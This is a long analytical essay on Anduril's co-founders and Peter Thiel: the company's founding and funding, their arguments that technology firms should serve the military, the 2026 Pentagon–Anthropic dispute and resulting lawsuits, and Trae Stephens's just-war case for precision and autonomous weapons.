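# Anduril's Co-founders and Peter Thiel on Technology and National Defense

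## Who founded Anduril, and what ties them to Peter Thiel?

Anduril Industries is an American weapons company based in Costa Mesa, California. It builds drones, missiles, surveillance towers and uncrewed submarines, along with Lattice, software that combines their sensor data into one picture and coordinates the machines. Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joseph Chen founded it in 2017. Schimpf is chief executive, Stephens is executive chairman and Grimm is chief operating officer. Luckey is the best known of the founders.

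Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, is connected to Anduril through two other companies he co-founded, Palantir and Founders Fund, though he is not one of Anduril's five founders. Three of the five came from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, armed forces and businesses. Stephens is also a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm founded in 2005 that has backed Anduril from the start. Since 2018, members of this circle have argued in op-eds, speeches and interviews that technology companies should work for the military, that building weapons can be morally right, and that the United States buys its weapons badly.

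A prime contractor, or prime, is a large company, such as Lockheed Martin, that contracts directly with the Pentagon for major weapons and passes much of the work to smaller suppliers. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025.) Primes do much of their development work under cost-plus contracts, which repay a supplier's costs and add a fee. Suppose a company expects a new missile to cost $100 million to develop and negotiates an $8 million fee. If the work costs $150 million, the government pays $158 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company would lose $42 million. Cost-plus therefore leaves the government with most of the risk of overruns and gives the supplier little reason to hurry. People in the circle often treat it as simply a reward for waste, which is a little unfair, because federal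 law forbids a fee that rises as a percentage of actual spending, and few firms would offer a fixed price for something nobody has built.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same definition. This excludes a drone that a pilot steers by radio and an aircraft that flies itself but waits for a person to choose each target. Much of what Anduril sells is autonomous only in the looser sense that it navigates and monitors its surroundings by itself.

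### Five careers

Luckey came from consumer electronics. He built a virtual-reality headset as a teenager, offered it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in August 2012, and sold his company, Oculus, to Facebook in 2014 for at least $2 billion. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, was an early Oculus investor, according to VRROOM's *Inside Palmer Luckey’s Bid To Build A Border Wall*, a repost of Steven Levy's 2018 Wired profile. The firm had therefore already invested successfully in Luckey three years before Anduril was founded. Chen was an engineer at Oculus and a former paratrooper in the Army National Guard. He is the only one of the five co-founders who has served in the armed forces.

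The other three founders were familiar with government. Stephens studied Arabic and computational linguistics, began his career in intelligence, and joined Palantir early. According to his biography for Uncapped with Jack Altman's *Trae Stephens from Founders Fund* (2025), he led teams there working on growth in the intelligence and defense business and on international expansion. He moved to Founders Fund around the beginning of 2014. Grimm was a colleague at Palantir. As a student, Schimpf founded and led Cornell University's autonomous-vehicle program, whose teams entered the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He then became an early hire at Palantir, where, according to Milken Institute's *Brian Schimpf*, he built Foundry, one of its main products, and rose to director of engineering.

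### From a retreat to a company

*Anduril Industries*, a long company profile by Harrison and Maini (2026) for Contrary Research, gives the fullest account of the founding. Luckey and Stephens met in 2014 at a Founders Fund retreat on Sonora Island in British Columbia. Stephens had been at the firm for about six months, and it had assigned him to find the next Palantir or SpaceX in defense. They talked about what they might build together, but Luckey was working for Facebook, and they didn't start anything at the time.

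Stephens spent two years looking for a defense startup worth backing and did not find one. He concluded that the country needed another specialist supplier much less than it needed a new prime contractor that could compete directly with Lockheed and Raytheon, and nobody seemed to be building one.

Luckey telephoned Stephens toward the end of 2016, according to *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, an interview in Arena magazine. Harrison and Maini also place the contact in 2016, on the first day after Facebook fired Luckey. But IBTimes UK's 2017 article *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey working on defence startup* reports that he left Facebook in March of that year. Perhaps Luckey knew he was on his way out well before his formal exit. He has always blamed his firing on a $9,000 donation to a pro-Trump group, as he told The Logan Bartlett Show in *How Palmer Luckey Got Fired For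 Making a $9,000 Donation*. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that political views were not the reason.

In those same weeks, after the November 2016 election, Stephens also worked on Donald Trump's transition team for the Defense Department, which prepared the new administration to take over the Pentagon. Thiel sat on the transition's executive committee. Anduril did not yet exist, so Stephens could not steer contracts to it, but he was learning who would run the Pentagon and what they wanted at about the time he was deciding what kind of company to start.

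Stephens recruited Grimm, whom he called "the best person I know at starting a company", and Luckey brought in Chen. Harrison and Maini write that a week after Luckey left Facebook, the four pitched about half a dozen potential recruits over lunch at his house. All the recruits signed up, including Schimpf, the last founder to join.

The press learned of Luckey's startup in June 2017. IBTimes UK reported that he was funding it himself and that it had a few employees. He had already met the interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, to discuss using sensors on the Mexican border, and had reportedly discussed the idea with Trump's strategist Steve Bannon. "We need a new kind of defense company," Luckey said in a statement to the New York Times. Fortune (2017) reprinted the statement and added that Thiel's fund planned to support the effort.

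### Whose idea was it?

Accounts of Anduril's origins differ in emphasis. In Arena's introduction to a conversation with Stephens, he and Luckey had been considering a real version of Stark Industries, the fictional arms maker in *Iron Man*, that would develop products with its own money and sell them off the shelf. Schimpf describes a larger group. "We had been talking for years" about the need for a new prime contractor, he says in Lux Capital's *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*. He says Silicon Valley had learned to write software in a new way and the military needed cheaper and more autonomous systems, but the defense industry had noticed neither. He credits the group's time at Palantir with showing them the problem, and Luckey with "brilliant ideas" about the technology.

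These accounts can just about be reconciled, but Schimpf's "we" is hard to explain. If he joined at a lunch a week after Luckey left Facebook, as Harrison and Maini say, he can hardly have spent years planning the company with Luckey. He may well mean conversations among Palantir colleagues, in which case several people reached the idea of a new prime separately. Harrison and Maini credit Stephens with concluding that the country needed one, and Arena credits Luckey and Stephens jointly with the Stark Industries model. None of these accounts credits Thiel with the idea, but his firm gave Stephens the assignment that started his search and later provided the money.

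These accounts are all recollections, given after the company had succeeded and mostly to friendly listeners. Lux Capital, for example, is a large investor in Anduril, and Contrary Research sells a book about the company and thinks it may be the most important of the more than 500 companies it has covered. The reports from 2017 are better evidence of what the founders were doing at the time, and they describe a small border-surveillance startup with an ambitious slogan. The claim that the founders already intended to build missiles and fighter aircraft rests on their word, though Schimpf remembers venture capitalists finding the plan for a broad range of products "weird". General Catalyst, which joined Founders Fund in the 2017 seed round, likewise recalls "the audacity of their ambition" in *The Story of Anduril* (2025).

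### What Palantir and SpaceX had taught them

Stephens had been told to match Palantir and SpaceX, which had both gone to court for the right to compete. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for buying rocket launches in bulk from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without taking other bids. The two sides settled in January 2015, and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

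Palantir sued the Army in June 2016 over plans for a new version of the Army's battlefield intelligence system. The Army intended to pay a contractor to develop the software from scratch, although Palantir already sold a product that it believed would do the job. Palantir argued that the Army had violated a 1994 federal law that tells agencies to consider commercial products before they commission new ones. The Court of Federal Claims agreed that October, weeks before Luckey's call to Stephens. The ruling only gave Palantir a chance to be considered, and the Army did not choose its software until 2019.

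Palantir had sold to intelligence agencies and parts of the military for years before it sued the government, and Stephens had worked on that business, so Harrison and Maini overstate the case when they write that it had to sue for its first contracts. The founders still had reason to conclude that a better product was not enough if the rules, or the officials applying them, favored building to order. Anduril therefore hired lobbyists in its first week and was meeting officials and members of Congress within five days. Luckey calls the aim "legal enforcement of meritocracy". That is a flattering description of lobbying, but the Palantir ruling gives it some support, because the 1994 law was written to protect companies that finish a product before looking for a buyer.

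Stephens says in Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory* that Anduril started out "where Palantir was in year ten". The company's early record supports his claim fairly well. A trial of its surveillance towers on the southern border led to its first program of record, a program with its own place in the federal budget. Schimpf says this came about two years after Anduril started and was worth a quarter of a billion dollars. He estimates that SpaceX and Palantir needed five to ten years to get real traction.

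### Who paid, and who gains

Founders Fund has invested in every round Anduril has raised. In August 2024 it co-led a $1.5 billion round with Sands Capital, according to Cooley's *Founders Fund Co-Leads Anduril's $1.5 Billion Series F* (2024), a press release from the fund's lawyers. The round valued Anduril at $14 billion. In June 2025 the fund invested $1 billion in a $2.5 billion round that valued the company at $30.5 billion. Mathews (2025) reported in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation* that this was the largest single investment the firm had ever made.

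Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led the next round, a $5 billion investment in May 2026 at a valuation of $61 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Founders Fund also took part. Before the round closed, The Information saw financial documents that put the firm's share at about $624 million and its total investment at no less than $2.6 billion. In October 2026, Anduril let current and former employees sell shares at a valuation of about $90 billion, which the company confirmed, according to Dina's *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (2026).

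A $1 billion investment at a $30.5 billion valuation buys about 3.3% of a company. The shares Anduril issued in May 2026 would have diluted that stake to about 3.0%, worth $2.7 billion at a $90 billion valuation. On paper, the investment would have nearly tripled in value in sixteen months. This rough estimate assumes that the published valuations include the new money, and it ignores stock grants to staff.

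Anduril's founders and Thiel stand to profit if their arguments about defense prevail. Anduril had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025, so investors who valued it at $90 billion were paying about 41 times a year's sales. That price makes sense only if the Pentagon moves much more of its spending toward the kind of weapons Anduril makes, which the founders urge it to do. Stephens stands to gain both as a co-founder and as a partner in Founders Fund, which financed the company, and Thiel stands to gain through the same firm. They could still be right, and they may have invested because they believed the case. Stephens was looking for a new prime contractor before Anduril existed. But their confidence is poor evidence for their claims about cost, speed or need, which have to be supported by figures from people with less to gain.

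The ties to government have also grown closer since the 2016 transition. 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, bought into Anduril in the June 2025 round. Since then Anduril has won 135 more federal contracts and received around $1.8 billion from them, according to an ABC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Another Pentagon Contract Benefits Trump’s Family* (2026). This sequence alone does not show favoritism. Anduril beat Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman to a place in the Air Force's uncrewed fighter program in 2024, under President Biden. Asked about Luckey's links with the Trump administration, Schimpf said, "We win based on the merits".

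On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare and the weapons it will require, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). Anduril could benefit directly from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons, a concern raised within a week in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026). Hegseth expects the findings in 120 days, or late January 2027.

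## Why do they say technology companies should serve the military?

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and Google agreed to supply software to help sort it. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) recounts that thousands of Google employees protested because they feared the work could lead to autonomous weapons. In June 2018 Google announced that it would leave the program.

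Luckey and Stephens, whose company was a year old, answered the protesters that August in a Washington Post op-ed, *Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military*. Luckey summed up the message on his website, writing that the industry "needs to get smart on national security" and that in many cases this "will mean picking sides". Their argument depends on a prediction that the country that leads in AI will set the rules for its use. If so, an engineer who refuses to work for the Pentagon makes it more likely that China or Russia will decide how armies use AI, without keeping AI out of war.

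Google's exit did little to slow the Pentagon, though. Other companies, including Palantir, took on the work, and The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril had won a Maven contract. If a rival will replace any company that leaves, one refusal does little harm to the country and little to prevent the weapons the protesters feared. The prediction about rules is also doubtful. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but it later had to negotiate limits on them with the Soviet Union. And "picking sides" confuses loyalty to a country with willingness to do a particular job. A Google engineer could hope that America stays ahead of China and still not want to work on software that finds targets.

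### Thiel's case against Google

Thiel took up the argument in July 2019, when he told a conservative conference in Washington that Google's conduct seemed treasonous and that the FBI and CIA should investigate. A calmer version followed on August 1 in the New York Times. Thiel (2019), in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI is a military technology. As with nuclear fission, generals will be among its first users, mostly for mundane jobs such as computer vision and data analysis.
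2. Work done in China can reach the Chinese army. Thiel quotes Ash Carter, a former defense secretary, who said that a company working there cannot know whether its project is for the military. He adds that in 2017 Xi Jinping wrote "civil-military fusion" into the Communist Party's constitution.
3. Google opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017, and a year later it announced that it was abandoning Maven.
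4. Google is therefore helping a rival's army while refusing to help its own country's.

This is part of Thiel's broader complaint about American elites, who in his view kept indulging China after the Soviet collapse removed the strategic reason for it. He thinks Google's talk of benefiting all of humanity is a way to evade responsibility for the good of the country.

In the same piece Thiel concedes that AI has civilian uses and is a "dual use" technology. This weakens his case more than he admits, because readers then need to know what the Beijing lab was working on, and he offers only a statement by Fei-Fei Li, the executive who opened it, that it did basic research. Google publishes much of its basic research, so Chinese military engineers could read it wherever the company did the work. A lab in Beijing also trains people who may later work for Chinese employers, but Thiel does not make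 that argument. Google's published research benefits the Pentagon too. The American military now uses language models based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Thiel overstates the Chinese rule as well. He writes that it mandates sharing all research done in China with the army, but the party's constitution only lists military-civil fusion among the country's development strategies. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai called it a myth that every Chinese company already takes part. Still, Thiel could make his argument with a weaker claim that is much easier to defend, that a foreign company in Beijing has no reliable way to keep its work from the army.

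The accusation combines two decisions, opening the lab and leaving Maven, and only the first may have given China anything. Google would have been hypocritical if it had knowingly done for the Chinese army what it refused to do for the Pentagon, but it denied working with the Chinese army at all. A week before the op-ed, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and President Trump had looked into Google's work in China and found no cause for concern.

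Critics pointed to Thiel's own investments. The op-ed mentions that he was an early investor in DeepMind, the AI company Google later bought. It does not mention Palantir or Anduril, which wanted the kind of work Google had given up, or Facebook, Google's rival in advertising, where Thiel sat on the board. These interests don't make his premises false, but they matter for the claims a reader had to take on trust, such as what Chinese engineers would learn from the lab.

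### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the circle had to respond to Anthropic, a company that wanted to work for the military. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude AI models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

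In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. That designation can shut a company out of defense work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

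Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defense contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with the company.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had defended the two limits on different grounds. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's AI too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI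 can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up.

By the standards of the 2018 and 2019 op-eds, Anthropic had picked the right side. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had done roughly the opposite of Google, which had left a Pentagon program and opened a lab in Beijing. The op-eds don't explain why Anthropic should also have to accept every use the law permits.

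### "Corporatocracy"

Luckey told the New York Post that when a company applies standards beyond what the law requires in deciding whom to work with, it puts executives in the place of elected leaders. He said anyone who wants that does "not believe in this democratic experiment" and wants a "corporatocracy". Angelo reports that Luckey thinks companies should defer to elected leaders whoever is in the White House.

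Luckey talks mostly about whom a company may sell to, and his argument is strongest there. An arms maker that supplied one ally and refused another would be running its own foreign policy, a power nobody had voted to give it. The argument is weaker when applied to limits on how a customer may use a product. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon could reject those terms and buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon signed deals.

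Luckey's worry is more serious when the military depends on a single supplier. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on the government's classified networks. Once military planners have built their work around one model, a clause in its contract could hinder a commander in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

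The difficulty is that "lawful" leaves a lot open. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy that a defense secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses therefore agrees, in part, to whatever its customer decides to allow. Voters can punish a government that goes too far, but only at the next election and only if they find out. Companies can also lawfully refuse a contract.

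So Luckey's argument shows that the Pentagon was entitled to drop Anthropic, and Amodei had already called this the Pentagon's "prerogative". But the argument doesn't justify barring other contractors from using Claude in their own defense work. To bar them, the government needs evidence that Anthropic is dangerous, and its unwillingness alone is not enough.

Luckey's position is hard to explain by money alone, because the circle's financial interests in the quarrel were mixed. Anduril had been working with OpenAI on defenses against drones since late 2024, but Palantir had helped bring Claude to defense agencies, and Founders Fund helped lead Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, two weeks before the designation.

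*Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together* (Stephens, 2026), a March 30 essay in The Free Press, spreads the blame more widely. The magazine presented the essay as a way out of a choice between "a broken bureaucracy that stymies innovation" and "an unelected tyranny of technologists". The proposed remedy is for Congress and Silicon Valley to "govern and build together".

That is hard to reconcile with Luckey's rule. If the bureaucracy is broken, there is less reason to defer automatically to its judgment about which uses of AI are safe. And if technologists are to govern alongside Congress, unelected people will share public power. Perhaps "govern" just means that engineers should advise officials and take government jobs, as Stephens did on the 2016 transition team. On that reading the two men's views are compatible, but it doesn't settle what an engineer should do when officials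 ignore the advice, which is roughly the situation Anthropic faced.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and misused the statute. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, which officials produced after taking two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged. They had since backed away from their main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after portraying it as a saboteur. She did not question the Pentagon's freedom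 to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, instead sided with the Pentagon under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work.

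On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

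The rulings differ most over how much suspicion is enough. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. It does train each new version, so Katsas's fear about the model's design could apply to that work. But the same fear could apply to any company that writes software for weapons, including Anduril. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If the September ruling stands, a future administration that disliked Luckey's politics might use the same power against Anduril.

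### Deferring to a government they advise

Luckey's role in government has grown since that interview. He leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon study, with Musk and Gingrich. The study will recommend weapons and propose how to start developing, testing and fielding them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*. In his memo, Hegseth names AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology as the fields that will change warfare. The findings will come in a public report with a classified annex.

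Hegseth says the project is not about new strategies or policies, though a list of weapons to buy is a kind of policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will commission the work through an outside organization not named in the memo. Michael also negotiated with Amodei and wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's designation. Musk, like Luckey, has a business interest in the findings, since xAI is now one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

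In a hostile column, *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, Waldman (2026) accuses Luckey of steering defense in a direction "that just happens to be in his economic interest", but grants that Luckey's story about expensive old weapons and the value of drones "isn't necessarily wrong in its particulars".

Luckey's position is technically consistent, because a citizen can try to persuade the government and then obey its decision. The Pentagon also has good reason to consult people who know about drones. But the claim that these decisions are "in the hands of the people" is weaker because Anduril hired lobbyists in its first week and one of its founders is now helping to choose what the government will want. Officials could read and reject the two conditions Anthropic stated in a contract, but an adviser's influence on a classified list of future weapons is harder for voters to see and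 much harder for them to reverse.

Luckey also seems to defer mainly to Washington. On November 17, 2026, he revealed that he has been developing a seastead, an artificial settlement at sea, where industries such as oil refining and metal processing could operate without the "state/local laws" that he thinks cripple them. *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (Fox and Lion, 2026) quotes him calling it a "relief valve" for outdated rules. Voters elect state and local governments too, and although moving offshore to avoid their laws may be legal, Anthropic's refusal to sign was also legal.

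### Thiel's fear of a world government

Since 2019 Thiel has spoken more and more about a danger from governments themselves. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, and in private lectures in San Francisco that fall, he argued that fear of catastrophes such as nuclear war, climate change and AI could persuade people to accept a world government. He reasons that if a technology could end civilization, controlling it in one country is not enough, because any other country could still build it. To prevent dangerous AI, an authority would have to watch computers everywhere, and an authority that strong would be hard to remove. Thiel, who is a Christian, connects such an authority with the Antichrist, a ruler in biblical prophecy who comes to power promising peace and safety.

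Thiel does not deny that the dangers are real, and he has a point about enforcement, since a computer program is easier to hide than a missile silo. But shared rules need not lead to a single ruler. Countries have banned biological weapons and restricted nuclear tests by treaty while keeping their own governments. Thiel also says little about how the world should handle a technology that does need common limits.

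In the 2019 op-ed, Thiel distrusted Google for speaking on behalf of humanity, and in these lectures he distrusts campaigners for global safety for much the same reason. His view fits well with the co-founders' work because Anduril arms the United States, and a heavily armed United States competing with China is an obstacle to any world government.

The fit is worse on surveillance. Thiel said in 2018 that "AI is communist", meaning that it helps a central authority watch and control people. Amodei's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans comes from a similar fear, while Luckey would leave the matter to the law. Douthat suggested that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel's companies were building. Thiel replied that he did not think he was doing that, which barely addresses the concern.

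Suppose a future president signed, and the Senate approved, a treaty that opened every large AI data center to international inspectors. Under Luckey's rule, American companies would have to comply because elected leaders had approved it. Thiel would probably see the treaty as a step toward the government he fears most and want somebody to refuse.

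## How does Trae Stephens justify building weapons?

The case for helping the Pentagon also needs an argument that building weapons can be right, because a duty to serve one's country would not excuse work that is wrong in itself. Stephens has made that argument more fully than the other founders. He is a Christian and relies on just war theory, a moral tradition about when a country may go to war and how it may fight. He made the argument in Paradox Podcast's *Just warfare in the age of technology* (October 2019) and again in Shawn Ryan Show's *Inside Anduril's AI Superweapons* (2025).

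### The rules of just war

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa who died in 430, usually gets credit for founding the just war tradition, though Cicero had written about just causes for war more than four centuries earlier. Thomas Aquinas drew up a list of tests in the thirteenth century, which Augustine had never done. Aquinas held that a war needs a legitimate authority to declare it, a just cause and a right intention, which excludes cruelty and the lust for power. Later writers added that war must be a last resort, have a reasonable chance of success and promise enough good to outweigh its harm.

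Other rules apply once the fighting starts. Chapa (2025), an Air Force officer and philosopher, explained them to a Christian audience as necessity, discrimination and proportionality. Necessity allows only force that serves a military purpose. Discrimination requires soldiers to aim attacks at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality limits the harm that an attack may do to civilians as a side effect. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot knowing that the blast could hurt a family nearby, but flattening a village to kill one sniper would do far too much harm for the gain.

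Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers can fight justly in an unjust war. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought they could if they followed the rules of conduct. Jeff McMahan replied in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers without a just cause have nothing good to weigh against the deaths they cause, so almost none of their attacks can be proportionate. If McMahan is right, a more accurate missile makes an aggressor's attacks less terrible but not permissible.

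### From Augustine to accuracy

Stephens starts by arguing that force is necessary. He said on Uncapped with Jack Altman that a person can be a pacifist only under a government with a monopoly on violence, because someone else is then protecting them. He overstates this a little, since some early Christians refused to fight under a government that persecuted them. Pacifism without protection is possible, though the pacifist may be killed. The argument also doesn't apply to most of Anduril's critics, who accept that countries need armies but worry about particular weapons or wars.

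Stephens wants people who have to fight to hit only their intended targets. In the Sourcery interview, he says weapons grew more lethal until the atomic bomb in 1945, when humanity decided it did not want to go further. Since then, he says, armies have moved toward less lethal, more accurate weapons. In his view, autonomous machines continue this trend and take soldiers out of "dull, dirty, dangerous jobs". He therefore presents Anduril's work as an advance in just war theory.

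Stephens's history is wrong about nuclear weapons. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. His history is more accurate about conventional bombing. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of what American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War and about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

But those two wars also show a gap in his argument, because the United States and its allies fought the second with much better weapons, though for a much worse reason. In 1991 they drove an invading Iraqi army out of Kuwait with the authorization of the UN Security Council. In 2003 they invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have.

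Stephens mentions just cause but, oddly, describes it as a matter of how good the information is and whether an action will solve the problem. Those are sensible things to ask before a strike, but just cause traditionally means a wrong serious enough to justify war, such as an invasion. Under his definition, a well-informed strike in an unjust war could have just cause. Engineering helps even less with right intention. Augustine thought the real evils of war were things like cruelty and the lust for power, which a ruler can have whatever type of weapon he uses.

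His favorite example has a similar limit. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), an interview with Kara Swisher, he cites the killing of al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul in July 2022. The missile carried no explosive, and he says nobody else was injured. The strike is good evidence that precision can spare bystanders, but it does little to support the case for autonomy or for new defense companies, because people chose the target and the missile was reportedly a version of the Hellfire, which Lockheed Martin makes.

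The argument also assumes that the United States will usually be the just side. Josh Wolfe, whose firm Lux Capital invests in Anduril, recommended Stephens's *The Ethics of an Arms Race* (2021), warning that if American leadership recedes, rivals with opposite values will fill the void. That may be a good reason for America to stay strong, but it can't establish whether a given American war is just, because the tradition requires judging each war separately.

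### A drone that waits for its target

In the fall of 2022, Anduril introduced its first explosive weapon, a version of its Altius drone. It is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area until its operator finds a target. Stephens told Intelligencer that a helicopter can launch an Altius from a tube, use it to look around, and then turn it into a weapon. He compared it with the unguided artillery in Ukraine, which was tearing up farmland and killing civilians.

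When an enemy mortar crew is firing from the edge of a village, an unguided shell fired at it from far away can easily miss by a hundred meters and land on a house. A drone operator can see the crew, wait for a child to leave the road, and call off the attack if the child stays. Stephens is right that in this case the drone makes it easier to obey the principles of discrimination and proportionality. An army that has the drone and still fires shells into the village has less excuse than it had before.

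But an invader could use the same drone just as effectively. Russia has used its own loitering munition, the Lancet, throughout its war in Ukraine. Although a careful operator can use such a weapon to protect villagers, a careless or malicious one can use it to hunt them individually.

A cheap drone also changes how often an army attacks. Suppose an artillery strike kills five civilians on average and a drone strike kills one. An army that makes 100 artillery strikes kills 500 civilians. If drones are so cheap, and so safe for their operators, that the army makes 600 drone strikes instead, it kills 600 civilians, even though each strike kills fewer.

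According to *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), technology that lowers the risk to soldiers can make their leaders more likely to use force. Stephens is right to count the lower risk as an ethical good, but soldiers' deaths are also one of the main reasons voters turn against a war. The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan for years, and it probably would not have sent pilots or ground troops on every one of those missions.

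Stephens argues that cheap, accurate weapons deter enemies from starting a war at all. They might, but deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and a rival that sees thousands of cheap drones may conclude that it needs its own quickly. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* discusses this problem as part of *jus ante bellum*, the ethics of preparing for war. It accepts that a standing army is justified because it protects people's basic rights. It adds that a country developing AI weapons must consider how other countries will see its work, since fear could push them to field such weapons without enough testing.

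Accuracy doesn't help when the operator has the wrong target. On August 29, 2021, American forces followed an aid worker's white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook him for a bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike. The missile hit the car the crew had aimed at. If anything, the long wait made things worse, because analysts mistook ordinary errands, such as loading containers of water, for preparations to attack. The strike that killed Zawahiri in the same city eleven months later differed mostly in the quality of the intelligence.

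Critics of AI in war also cite the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Iran. No public evidence connects Anduril with it. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, note that key details of how the US used AI in that war remain hidden, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what part, if any, software played. But if the attackers misidentified the building, a more accurate missile would have made them more likely to hit the school.

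### Good quests

Even if building precise weapons is permissible, that doesn't give anyone a duty to build them. Stephens's argument for a duty comes from outside just war theory. In 2022, he and Markie Wagner, who founded an AI research and advisory firm, published the essay *Choose Good Quests* in Pirate Wires. The essay borrows the language of role-playing games. A "quest" is the goal around which a person organizes their life. A good quest makes the future better than the present, and a bad one improves little or does harm.

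Stephens and Wagner argue in the essay that the most capable people have a moral duty to take on good, hard quests, and that dropping out is "actually unethical". They reason that few good quests are easy, and that most of those left need a great deal of research, take years to make money or may be technically impossible. An experienced founder with money and a large network might succeed at one where almost anybody else would fail. If that founder buys a yacht or starts another task-management company instead, the hard problem probably goes unsolved.

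This view is demanding and attractive. Most people would think less of the essay's brilliant nuclear physicist who gives up on fusion to run a tiki bar in Bali. But a duty to do *something* useful is much easier to defend than a duty to do one particular thing, and the essay never shows that building weapons counts as useful work. It lists Luckey's decision to spend his Oculus money on Anduril as a good quest, alongside carbon removal and full-body medical scans, but gives no argument for including it.

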